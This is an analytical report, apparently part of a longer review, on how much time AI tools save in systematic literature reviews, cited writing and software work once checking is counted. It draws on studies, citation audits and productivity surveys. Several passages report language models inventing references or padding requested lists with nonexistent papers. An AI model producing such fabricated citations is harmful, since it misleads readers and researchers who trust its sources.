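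The 20 hours of machine time include no human review of the output, and this omission matters more than the uncertainty about the human hours. Judging by the quality scores, reviewers would probably need to check a good deal. The fully automated version kept 81% of the articles that the human group had included. In extraction, none of the five models tested averaged above 0.67 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high.

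Six epidemiologists also reviewed a sample of the extractions. They judged that only 40% of the mathematical models of disease spread AgentSLR extracted were relevant, though most details of the relevant ones were correct. AgentSLR repeatedly recorded results cited from earlier papers as new findings. The epidemiologists rated the system between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the type of data, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant usable with moderate supervision.

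The study recommends using AI to speed up reviews that people lead, especially by having people screen the abstracts and AI screen the full texts. This raised recall from 81% to 92%, partly because recall was measured against the human group's decisions, so that group's abstract screening could not miss any article counted as relevant. Having AI read every full text without screening abstracts first gave a recall of 89%. It took about five more machine hours and $267 more to convert the articles to text, and it left more irrelevant articles for people to remove.

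If we combine these figures with the 14 minutes per article from the study of the customised ChatGPT, the recommended version would take roughly 206 hours of human time, with 114 for abstract screening and 92 for checked extraction. That is 46% less than the 385 hours and would make the work about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 19 times based on machine hours. The two studies used different forms, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

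The same pattern appears across the studies in this section.

| Study | Step | How the times were obtained | Time saved | Checking included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová and colleagues | Screening | Human time logged, time operating the model estimated | About 98% | No |
| *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* | Screening and extraction | Human time estimated, machine time logged | 95% | No |
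| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* | Extraction | Average time per study | About 61% | Yes |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | Extraction | Recorded by participants | 27% | Yes |
| Ishikane and colleagues | Extraction | Recorded automatically | About 23% | Yes |

Savings are far smaller in the three studies that include checking, partly because all three cover extraction. But AI also saves less time on screening when people still make the decisions. In a test reported in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants picked the ten most relevant citations out of a hundred in 44% less time when a model had ranked the list first.

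In the studies that Bobrowska and colleagues collected, the median saving was 60% of time, based on only eight data points, and 65% of workload, based on 25. Workload often means the number of records that people no longer have to read, which overstates the time saved if the tool removes the easy records and leaves the difficult ones. The estimated time saved also depends on the assumed reading speed. The review lead in the gaze study took 62 seconds per abstract, about twice the 30 seconds in the worked example, so discarding the same 3,500 records would have saved that person about 61 hours instead of 29.

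### Useful but not ready to work alone

Researchers who recommend these tools often add that people must check the output. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, published up to mid-2025. They classed 118 of the papers on language models as entirely positive about the results, but 52% of these reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance needed for its intended use. The share was 67% among papers that were positive with reservations and 79% among mixed or negative ones.

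A researcher can hold both views, because a tool that saves hours of reading can still be too unreliable to exclude studies without supervision. However, the percentages reflect what authors chose to write, and a careful author may list more shortcomings than a careless one with a worse tool. The underlying dataset, SciLitBench, is also open to some doubt. The AgentSLR study left SciLitBench out of a detailed comparison because its public draft had unfilled placeholders and did not disclose how the evaluation labels were made.

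Commercial products often come with less evidence than research systems. Zabaleta and Lin found that 38% of papers since 2023 about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9% of papers about language models. Some of those papers probably just used a product to carry out a review, but their readers still can't tell how many studies the software may have missed.

### Old solutions announced as new

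In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and its first answer included a reference to a published solution. Erdős had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and spending five minutes on each citing paper would have taken about 58 hours.

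Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then asked GPT-5 about every problem that the site listed as open. That label meant little more than that at least one mathematician had searched for a solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that the model located full solutions to ten problems and significant partial results on ten others.

Sellke wrote that the problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, was less careful in an early post, which said that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. Weil later deleted the post.

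Some of these solutions would have been very hard to find with a keyword search. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and proves a more general result in different terms. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof is in an earlier paper in German. For problem 750, the model found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connected that result to the problem.

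Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check. (False citations are a bigger problem when models write the review itself.) Some checks required expertise. For problem 515, they had to confirm that the old paper defined a key term broadly enough to cover the case Erdős asked about. For problem 1043, GPT-5 translated and explained the German proof so they could verify it. They don't say how long the checking took, so the time saved by the whole project is unknown.

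The collection also describes a model that produced an old result without citing its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. GPT-5 gave several wrong arguments, then a correct and elegant proof of half of the answer. They completed the other half themselves and believed the result was new, until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published it almost three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether anything was known about the question, it found the paper.

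Models have since solved open problems as well. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which Google's Gemini examined 700 Erdős problems listed as open and settled 13. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Mathematicians now also post models' unsuccessful searches for existing solutions on the Erdős website, so that others know about them. A failed search makes it less likely that a solution exists but cannot rule one out.

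Researchers still need these searches even when a computer has checked a proof. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that some of the problems already had published solutions. Problem 397, for example, had appeared in a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

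## Does AI still save time on a written review once its claims and citations are checked?

After screening and extraction, a language model can draft a written account of the chosen studies, with a source for each claim, in minutes, but a careful author still has to check the draft against those sources. In a UK comparison that timed a whole review, AI saved 23% of the hours, even with revision time included. On a short summary, checking can take as much time as AI saved on the draft.

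### How a writing tool produces a cited summary

A language model that works from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting plausible words. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can combine real authors, a likely title and a well-known journal into a reference to a paper that does not exist. Retrieval-based tools reduce this risk by first finding passages in real papers, then writing from them.

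*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open tool of this kind. Its database holds 45 million papers, split into 250-word passages. A small model converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The tool picks the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, then adds results from a keyword search and a web search. A slower model processes each passage together with the question to score its relevance. The final ranking also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages per paper. For a question that spans several papers, the writing model receives only the ten best passages.

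The writing model drafts an answer and links its claims to passages. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that a topic is missing, searches again if necessary, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to claims that lack adequate support. Because the model adds these citations to sentences it has already written, they may not match the claims closely.

### Four ways a cited summary can fail

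A cited source may not exist. A title search usually reveals this quickly, and software can run thousands of such searches. But a matching title is not always enough. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, gives an example of a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that invented references can also appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The safest check is to open the paper itself.

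A cited source may be real but not support the claim. To check, someone has to find the relevant passage and read enough of the surrounding text to understand it. Lahlou and colleagues, who used language models to summarise 280 papers related to food systems, found it most effective to check concrete details such as sample sizes and numbers of interviews. That works less well for claims about what a study means.

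A source may support the claim but be weak or unrepresentative, such as a small survey that larger studies contradict. To catch this, the checker has to judge the study's methods and know what other studies found, not just read the cited passage. Claude's drafts for Lahlou and colleagues did not separate strong studies from weak ones. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with nonexistent references tended to cite more prominent authors in their real references than similar papers did. This may be because language models tend to cite prominent authors, but the people who wrote those papers may also have differed in other ways.

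Finally, the review may omit an important study, and finding the omission takes a separate search or an expert in the field. Lahlou and colleagues gave Claude 31 papers to review and found that its draft left out 11 of them. They could check the draft against their list of papers, but someone who lets the tool choose the papers has no such list.

### One review written twice

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares two reviews of how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, ran the comparison with two government departments between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience worked separately from the same briefing and selection criteria. One used no AI, while the other used the search tools Elicit and Consensus and the language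 models Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4. Both recorded their hours.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 | −7 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Analysing studies | 34 | 15 | −19 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −14 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 | +8.75 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −27.25 |

The researcher with AI finished a draft in 63.5 hours, compared with 99.5 hours without AI, a saving of 36%. Revision took 8.75 hours longer with AI, which used up about a quarter of the hours saved and reduced the overall saving to 23%. The total with AI includes four hours spent trying out tools, which an experienced user would not need.

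Senior staff found the AI-assisted draft repetitive and stilted, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It tended to present each paper's findings in isolation, whereas the other draft explained how they related. The researcher without AI had spent more than twice as long on analysis, and some of that time seems to have led to a better understanding of the studies. Closer reading also seems to have helped that researcher earlier in the project, when they read papers more closely during the search and then selected them faster.

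The reviewers apparently knew which draft was which, and several said the AI-assisted one made them more suspicious. They may therefore have asked for more changes than they would have in an identical draft by a person. But Claude did make errors. It said that one study did not cover the UK, when the paper mentioned the UK in a footnote, and it made more mistakes when combining many summaries than when analysing one paper at a time.

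Egan and colleagues report that the two reviews were similar in quality but drew on very different evidence. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, with only four in common. The AI-assisted review included eight studies from before 2010, compared with one in the other review, and 11 that focused on the UK, compared with four. Part of the difference came from the search tools. For the same question, the first pages of results from Google Scholar and Elicit had no papers in common.

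Each review identified six ways in which technology affects growth or productivity. Egan and colleagues considered four of these similar in theme across the two reviews, but the similarity was sometimes loose. Under "cost barriers", the review written without AI said that larger firms can better absorb the cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted one said that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A minister could base quite different policies on these two points.

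Each condition had only one researcher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the two people. Two researchers working without AI might also have finished 27 hours apart or chosen mostly different studies. The times for each stage are somewhat more informative. A generally faster worker would probably have been faster at every stage, but the researcher with AI was slower at selection and revision. Still, some people draft quickly and revise a lot. The result therefore shows that extra revision can offset part of the time saved, but not how much it usually offsets.

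The tools are also nearly three years old. Newer models can work with far more text at once, which may help them connect findings across papers and reduce revision. The comparison does not show how many of the 27 revision hours went into checking sources and how many into improving the prose, so it can't be used to predict how the total would change.

### How accurate are citations in research tools?

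Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on questions from several sciences and used two measures of whether its citations supported its text:

*citation recall = statements supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a source*

*citation precision = citations that are relevant and necessary ÷ all citations*

They combined precision and recall in an F1 score, which is *2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*. Suppose a summary makes 40 statements that need a source and its citations support 24 of them. Its recall is 60%. If 40 of its 50 citations are relevant and necessary, its precision is 80% and its F1 score is about 69 out of 100.

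The table shows F1 scores on questions that take several papers to answer. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model from 2024, and PaperQA2 is another literature review tool.

| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
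| OpenScholar with its own small model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its references. Retrieval largely solves that problem, but many citations still support their claims only weakly. A tool also loses points for unnecessary citations and for claims without any, so a score of 50 does not mean that half of the citations are false. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar cites about as accurately as human experts, so the low scores partly reflect a strict measure.

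They also asked 16 scientists to compare the tool's answers with 108 answers written by experts, which had taken an average of 56 minutes each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used its own small model. Yet on these mixed-field questions, the GPT-4o version had a lower citation score than the small-model version, 37.5 against 42.8. The scientists valued its broader coverage and better organisation. A reader's impression of a summary is therefore a poor guide to whether its citations are accurate.

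Ai2, which helped build OpenScholar, announced in *Now in Nature* (February 2026) that *Nature* had accepted the work. Later tests of other systems have mostly counted nonexistent sources, which are easier to identify than unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440 of them. The share that was invented ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model.

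Tools that search do much better, at least for short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on four cardiology topics, found no invented references when the tools returned up to ten per query. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of its total. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which they had requested 22 articles, and all ten came after the eleventh reference in a list. The model may have run out of suitable papers and invented others to fill the list. Asking for a fixed number of references is therefore risky when nobody knows how many suitable papers exist.

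### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published work show which errors remain after authors, and usually reviewers, have had a chance to catch them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined six conferences on language technology. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a much larger audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the detailed figures from that larger audit.

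| Audit | References or papers examined | Nonexistent or invalid references | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints | An estimated 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025, depending on the collection | Sharp rise from mid-2024 |
| Topaz's letter, according to CIDRAP | 97.1 million references in biomedical papers | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 277 in early 2026 |
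| Sakai and colleagues | 741,656 references in 17,842 papers | At least one in 295 papers | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security | 739 references in 604 papers | 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 suspicious references, checked by hand | 30 references in 14 papers | 3 in one conference's 2025 proceedings, 17 in its 2026 proceedings |

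All five audits found an increase, but their estimates of its size vary widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, were nonexistent in August 2025. At about 51 references per article, that is almost 1,400 nonexistent references per 10,000 articles. Topaz's letter, which also used PubMed Central, reports about 51 per 10,000 articles at the end of 2025, roughly 1/27 as many.

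Different methods probably explain most of this gap. Topaz's team compared each reference with the database record its identifier pointed to, so they could miss invented references that have no identifier. Zhao and colleagues counted references they could not find anywhere, then subtracted the share they would have expected based on the years before ChatGPT. Their figure could therefore include real but obscure sources if authors now cite more of those. It could also be too low, because a real title with invented authors passes their test.

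Language models did not cause all these errors. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in papers from before ChatGPT, and Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy a false reference from another source. But Zhao and colleagues found more nonexistent references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. The problem may be worse in literature reviews, since CIDRAP reports that the rate in Topaz's audit was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers.

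These percentages don't measure the error rate of an AI-written draft. They cover papers written with and without AI, and they leave out errors that authors corrected before submitting. They also exclude citations of real sources that do not support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and much harder to detect.

Peer review does not reliably remove the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints containing references that they could not match to any known work, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived into the published version. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

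### What checking costs

Suppose an AI-written review has 60 citations and each has a 3% chance of not supporting its claim. The 3% is an assumption, not a measured rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

*1 − 0.97^60 ≈ 84%*

On average, the review contains 1.8 unsupported citations. If finding and reading each cited passage takes five minutes, checking all 60 takes five hours. The chance of at least one error would be lower than 84% if errors tend to occur together, for example because the model misunderstood one topic, but checking every citation would take just as long.

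Five hours of checking makes little difference to the time saved on a large project. If the researcher in the UK comparison had needed five more hours to check citations, the saving would have fallen from 23% to 19%. On a short summary, checking takes up a much larger share of the time saved. The experts who wrote answers for the OpenScholar study needed 56 minutes each, and someone checking an AI-written answer would spend almost that long on 11 citations.

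Checking a random sample of 20 of the 60 citations takes only an hour and 40 minutes, but on average it finds just a third of the errors. If six of the 60 were unsupported, the sample would still miss all six about 8% of the time, so finding no errors in the sample doesn't mean there are none. It therefore makes sense to check every citation behind the main conclusions and sample the rest.

Software can also flag doubtful citations for a person to read. A hypothetical program that flags 90% of unsupported citations but also 10% of good ones would flag about 7.4 of the 60, and reading those would take 37 minutes. Nearly four in five flags would be false alarms, because good citations are much more common. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming that people make no mistakes when checking.

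| Method | Human time | Unsupported citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | None | 1.8 | 84% |
| Random sample of 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.2 | 70% |
| Program flags, person reads the flagged ones | 37 minutes | 0.18 | 16% |
| Person checks all 60 | 5 hours | 0 | 0% |

Automated checking is the best compromise here only because of the assumed 90% detection rate. OpenScholar's writing model already checks its own citations, but its scores still leave much room for improvement. A checker based on the same model might also repeat its mistakes, just as two runs of GPT-5.4 missed the same relevant papers in the gaze study.

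Checking whether a source exists is easier to automate, but false alarms are common there too. Sakai and colleagues inspected 2,950 papers that their software had flagged, and only 10% contained a nonexistent reference. Among papers with four or more flags, the share was about three quarters.

False alarms can also take longer than five minutes each to check. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged citations, of which 29% proved invalid. That would be about an hour per citation if everyone had worked full time, which they probably didn't. But a citation that software can't match is likely to be hard for a person to find too, and people have to search several places before concluding that a paper doesn't exist.

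### What a citation check cannot repair

Even checking all 60 citations can't show which studies the review should have cited but didn't. Lahlou and colleagues had two researchers and Claude each choose the 31 most relevant papers from the same 280. Only six papers were on both the researchers' joint list and Claude's. Claude then wrote a review from each list with the same instructions. The review based on its own choices was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' choices was critical and addressed power. Nobody had asked for either slant, and a reader who saw only one of the reviews would have had no reason to suspect it.

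The low overlap does not show that Claude chose badly, because the two researchers also agreed only modestly when they rated the papers separately (kappa 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude's agreement with one of them was lower, at 0.17. Relevance is partly a matter of judgment, so a second search is useful even when both lists look credible, as in the UK comparison.

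Lahlou and colleagues conclude that AI can broaden a review but saves less time than people expect. Users can correct most of its faults only if they know the field, which they usually learn by reading the papers. In the UK comparison, the researcher with AI saved about 27 hours on a review of 22 studies, or an hour and a quarter per study. Someone who then spent that long reading each paper would have saved no time overall, though they would know the literature much better.

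### Will people do the checking?

A tool can require its users to approve each stage, but they may approve it without reading. Islam, Sami and colleagues studied this problem in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) with CoSLR, a system that drafts research questions, search terms and a final report. Users must approve the search strategy, selected papers and report before the work can continue. In late 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes each and filled in a questionnaire.

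Respondents rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.02. About 35% answered 4 or 5, 35% were neutral, and 30% gave a low rating. People who expected to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more, though the correlation was weak (0.30). They may have been more enthusiastic about AI in general, or they may have expected a larger saving because they planned to skip the checking.

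The study measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and nobody completed a full review. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the required approvals. Islam and colleagues also did not test the accuracy of CoSLR's reports, so it is unclear whether the high ratings were justified. Even so, participants had little basis for trusting a system they had used for 15 minutes.

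About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, and some asked for clearer links between the report and its sources. Such links would make checking faster without making it less thorough. Islam and colleagues also suggest requiring users to open a cited source or confirm specific claims at the stages where an error would do the most harm. They cite earlier research in which people who had to think before accepting an AI's advice relied on it less but also liked the system less. A tool that requires proper checking may therefore lose users to one that only asks them to click "approve".

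## How far can estimates of time saved by users and language models be trusted?

Timing people with and without AI is slow and expensive, so most figures for the time AI saves come from users' own estimates or, increasingly, from a language model's. These estimates tend to be high. In the evidence that *Vibe Coding* reviews, users and vendors report the largest gains, independent studies measure the smallest effects, and the extremes are about 70 percentage points apart. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds mostly positive results but concludes that their apparent strength depends partly on how researchers measured productivity.

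### What a respondent has to imagine

To estimate how much faster AI makes them, people have to choose which tasks to count and guess how long those tasks would have taken without AI. They then have to compare that guess with the time they spent using AI, including checking and fixing its output.

How far these estimates can be trusted depends on what they compare. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated their productivity uplift from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times, compared with having no AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that Anthropic did not publish the question it asked them and that the figure could mean several things.

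A team of ten that says AI makes it four times as productive could mean three different things. The first is that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. The second is that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The third is that AI helps as much as thirty extra colleagues would, which is a much weaker claim because forty people would slow each other down. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the multiplier for Anthropic is about 1.55 in the second sense.

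Survey results also depend on the answer options. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, given to staff in August 2025, offered eight answers about productivity: six for getting more done in the same time, one for no change and one for getting less done. Someone who lost half their output would have ticked the same box as someone who lost 5%. The highest option was "more than 100%", so nobody could have reported a fourfold gain. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the rise to a fourfold gain in 2026 came from better models and how much from a different question.

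Asking about satisfaction can give a very different result from asking about time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% thought they saved less than an hour a week (2.5% of a 40-hour week). The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week. This survey also could not distinguish between larger savings, because its highest option was "two hours or more".

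### What people report

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected lower answers for value, because people also use AI for jobs that would take long by hand but matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

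For one value question, METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. For another, it asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should have produced about half the value in one month, but the answers did not match well. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire. It expected higher answers to this question, because copies would have to coordinate, but did not clearly find them. The wording alone may therefore account for much of the range from 1.4 to 2.

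METR removed ten other people's responses because they contained too many inconsistent or impossible answers. Among the rest, answers to the value questions correlated moderately with each other. This suggests that people have a fairly stable belief about how much AI helps them, though that belief could still be wrong.

The respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. They thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, which is a gain of 1.25 times, but they were in fact slower with AI. The survey's respondents were different people and may still have been right, but agreement between two sets of self-reports does not prove that either is accurate.

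METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They knew about this gap between believed and measured gains, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. They also do different work and may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions, and could not confirm any of their claims. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it did not show a gain anywhere near that large. Two others described abilities that METR doubted AI agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. However, people with extreme answers are a poor guide to how far typical respondents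 exaggerate.

The sample is another weakness. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and heavier users reported larger gains. People who find AI useless probably had less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it, although METR paid about 70% of the participants.

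The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That fits a belief in large gains, but METR considers it weak evidence. A language model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than they earned, and most of the benefit of extra work goes to the employer.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed a narrower group, 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. That is a factor of 1.5, or a third less time for the same output. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%.

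They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. That is about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27), and "time saved" has no clear meaning for it because nobody would otherwise have spent the time. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Answers about time fell into two clusters, and some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. They mentioned cleaning up Claude's code and trying to understand code they had not written, but also testing more thoroughly and persisting with problems they would once have abandoned.

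Anthropic notes that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% after its engineers adopted Claude Code, which roughly fits the reported gain. But Chen and Stratton found that pull requests can increase much faster than finished work. *Vibe Coding* rates Anthropic's evidence as low in quality for objective claims. The respondents volunteered, worked for the company that sells the tool and had to give their names. They also answered in bands 20 percentage points wide, so the averages are less exact than they look.

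### Do people count the checking?

Users who forget the time they spend checking will overstate how much they save. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, give some reason to think this happens. They surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people completed both surveys. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code.

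Vella and Blincoe asked participants to rate coding activities from 1 (much less time with AI) to 5 (much more). On average, reviewing, testing and debugging code were rated 0.26 points higher than designing, writing and restructuring it in October, and 0.53 points higher in April. The increase in this gap was statistically significant, although no single activity's rating changed significantly.

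Vella and Blincoe had expected more people to report extra reviewing and testing. They suggest that engineers may not think of judging an AI's suggestions while writing as "reviewing". They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. If engineers overlook this work when they describe their day, they may also leave it out when they estimate the time AI saves. The study did not measure hours, so it can't show how much time they leave out.

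In both rounds of Vella and Blincoe's study, 84% of participants said AI had made them more productive. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27% among those who answered twice. The study excluded people who had tried AI and stopped, so the 84% applies only to those who still used it. It also didn't define "productivity", so some participants may have meant speed and others the amount or quality of their work.

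Usage logs don't show whether users' estimates of time saved are accurate. In *Evolving with AI*, 82.3% of surveyed developers said that AI tools had increased their productivity. AI users in the logs typed about 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for other developers. The extra typing could be useful code or rework, and it doesn't measure how long the same work would have taken without AI.

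### How a model estimates time saved

A language model can also estimate from transcripts how long work would have taken without AI help. METR tested this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026.

GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then worked out which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same result. Its instructions were to count nothing for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Finally, METR divided the estimate for each day by the human time logged:

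*time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ logged human time with AI*

Suppose someone typed messages in nine of the ten-minute windows that METR counts, or 90 minutes, and the model estimated that the day's successful work would have taken six hours by hand. The time-saving factor would be 4 (360 ÷ 90). If the person also spent an hour reading the agent's code without typing, the real factor would be 2.4 (360 ÷ 150). The method misses this reading time, which inflates the factor, but it also counts a ten-second message as ten minutes, which lowers it.

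The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents may have made this person faster, but with only seven people, something else about this person or their work could explain the difference.

### How accurate are the model's guesses?

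METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken unaided, and another estimated this for eight transcripts from the resulting code changes alone. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

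A high correlation shows that the model generally gives longer estimates for longer tasks, but the hours can still be wrong. A model that doubled every human estimate would have a perfect correlation and still double the time savings factor. In most of the 34 cases, METR's model estimated more time than the people did.

A larger test found the opposite error. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) compares a model's estimates with those of 126 users for 258 sessions with Devin, the coding agent Cognition sells. Before correction, the model's estimates were about half the users'. Cognition had told the model to be conservative, for example by assuming that the engineer already had the necessary expertise. The direction of the error therefore depends on the instructions, and a correction for one system can't be assumed to work for another.

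After correction, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with users' estimates on sessions set aside for testing, and about half were within a factor of two of the users'. Cognition argues that random errors cancel out when a company adds up many sessions, but this does not remove errors in a consistent direction, and the users' total was still 1.4 times the model's. Roughly half the remaining disagreement came from differences between users, who work at different speeds and judge time differently.

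Both tests compared one estimate with another. If people overestimate how long work would have taken by hand, model estimates that match theirs will also be too high. Anthropic ran a stricter test with 1,000 software tasks from Jira for which developers had recorded their actual working time. The developers' own predictions correlated at 0.67 with the recorded times, and Claude's at 0.46. The test was hard because Claude had only the title and description of each task. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

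METR's 0.83 measures its model's agreement with human estimates, while the developers' 0.67 measures their agreement with recorded times. METR points out that its figure is higher, but its model may not predict actual working time any better than developers do.

### What transcripts leave out

METR calls its factors a soft upper bound on how much AI raised the staff's productivity, partly because the model tends to overestimate. It also notes that staff usually work on things they specialise in, so they would have been faster by hand than the imagined engineer, and that they did some work only because it took little effort with AI. One person said this was true of three and a half of eight pull requests, which made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Most staff also did not use Claude Code all day. Someone who spends four hours on tasks with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings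 gets through 20 hours of work in 8, a factor of 2.5.

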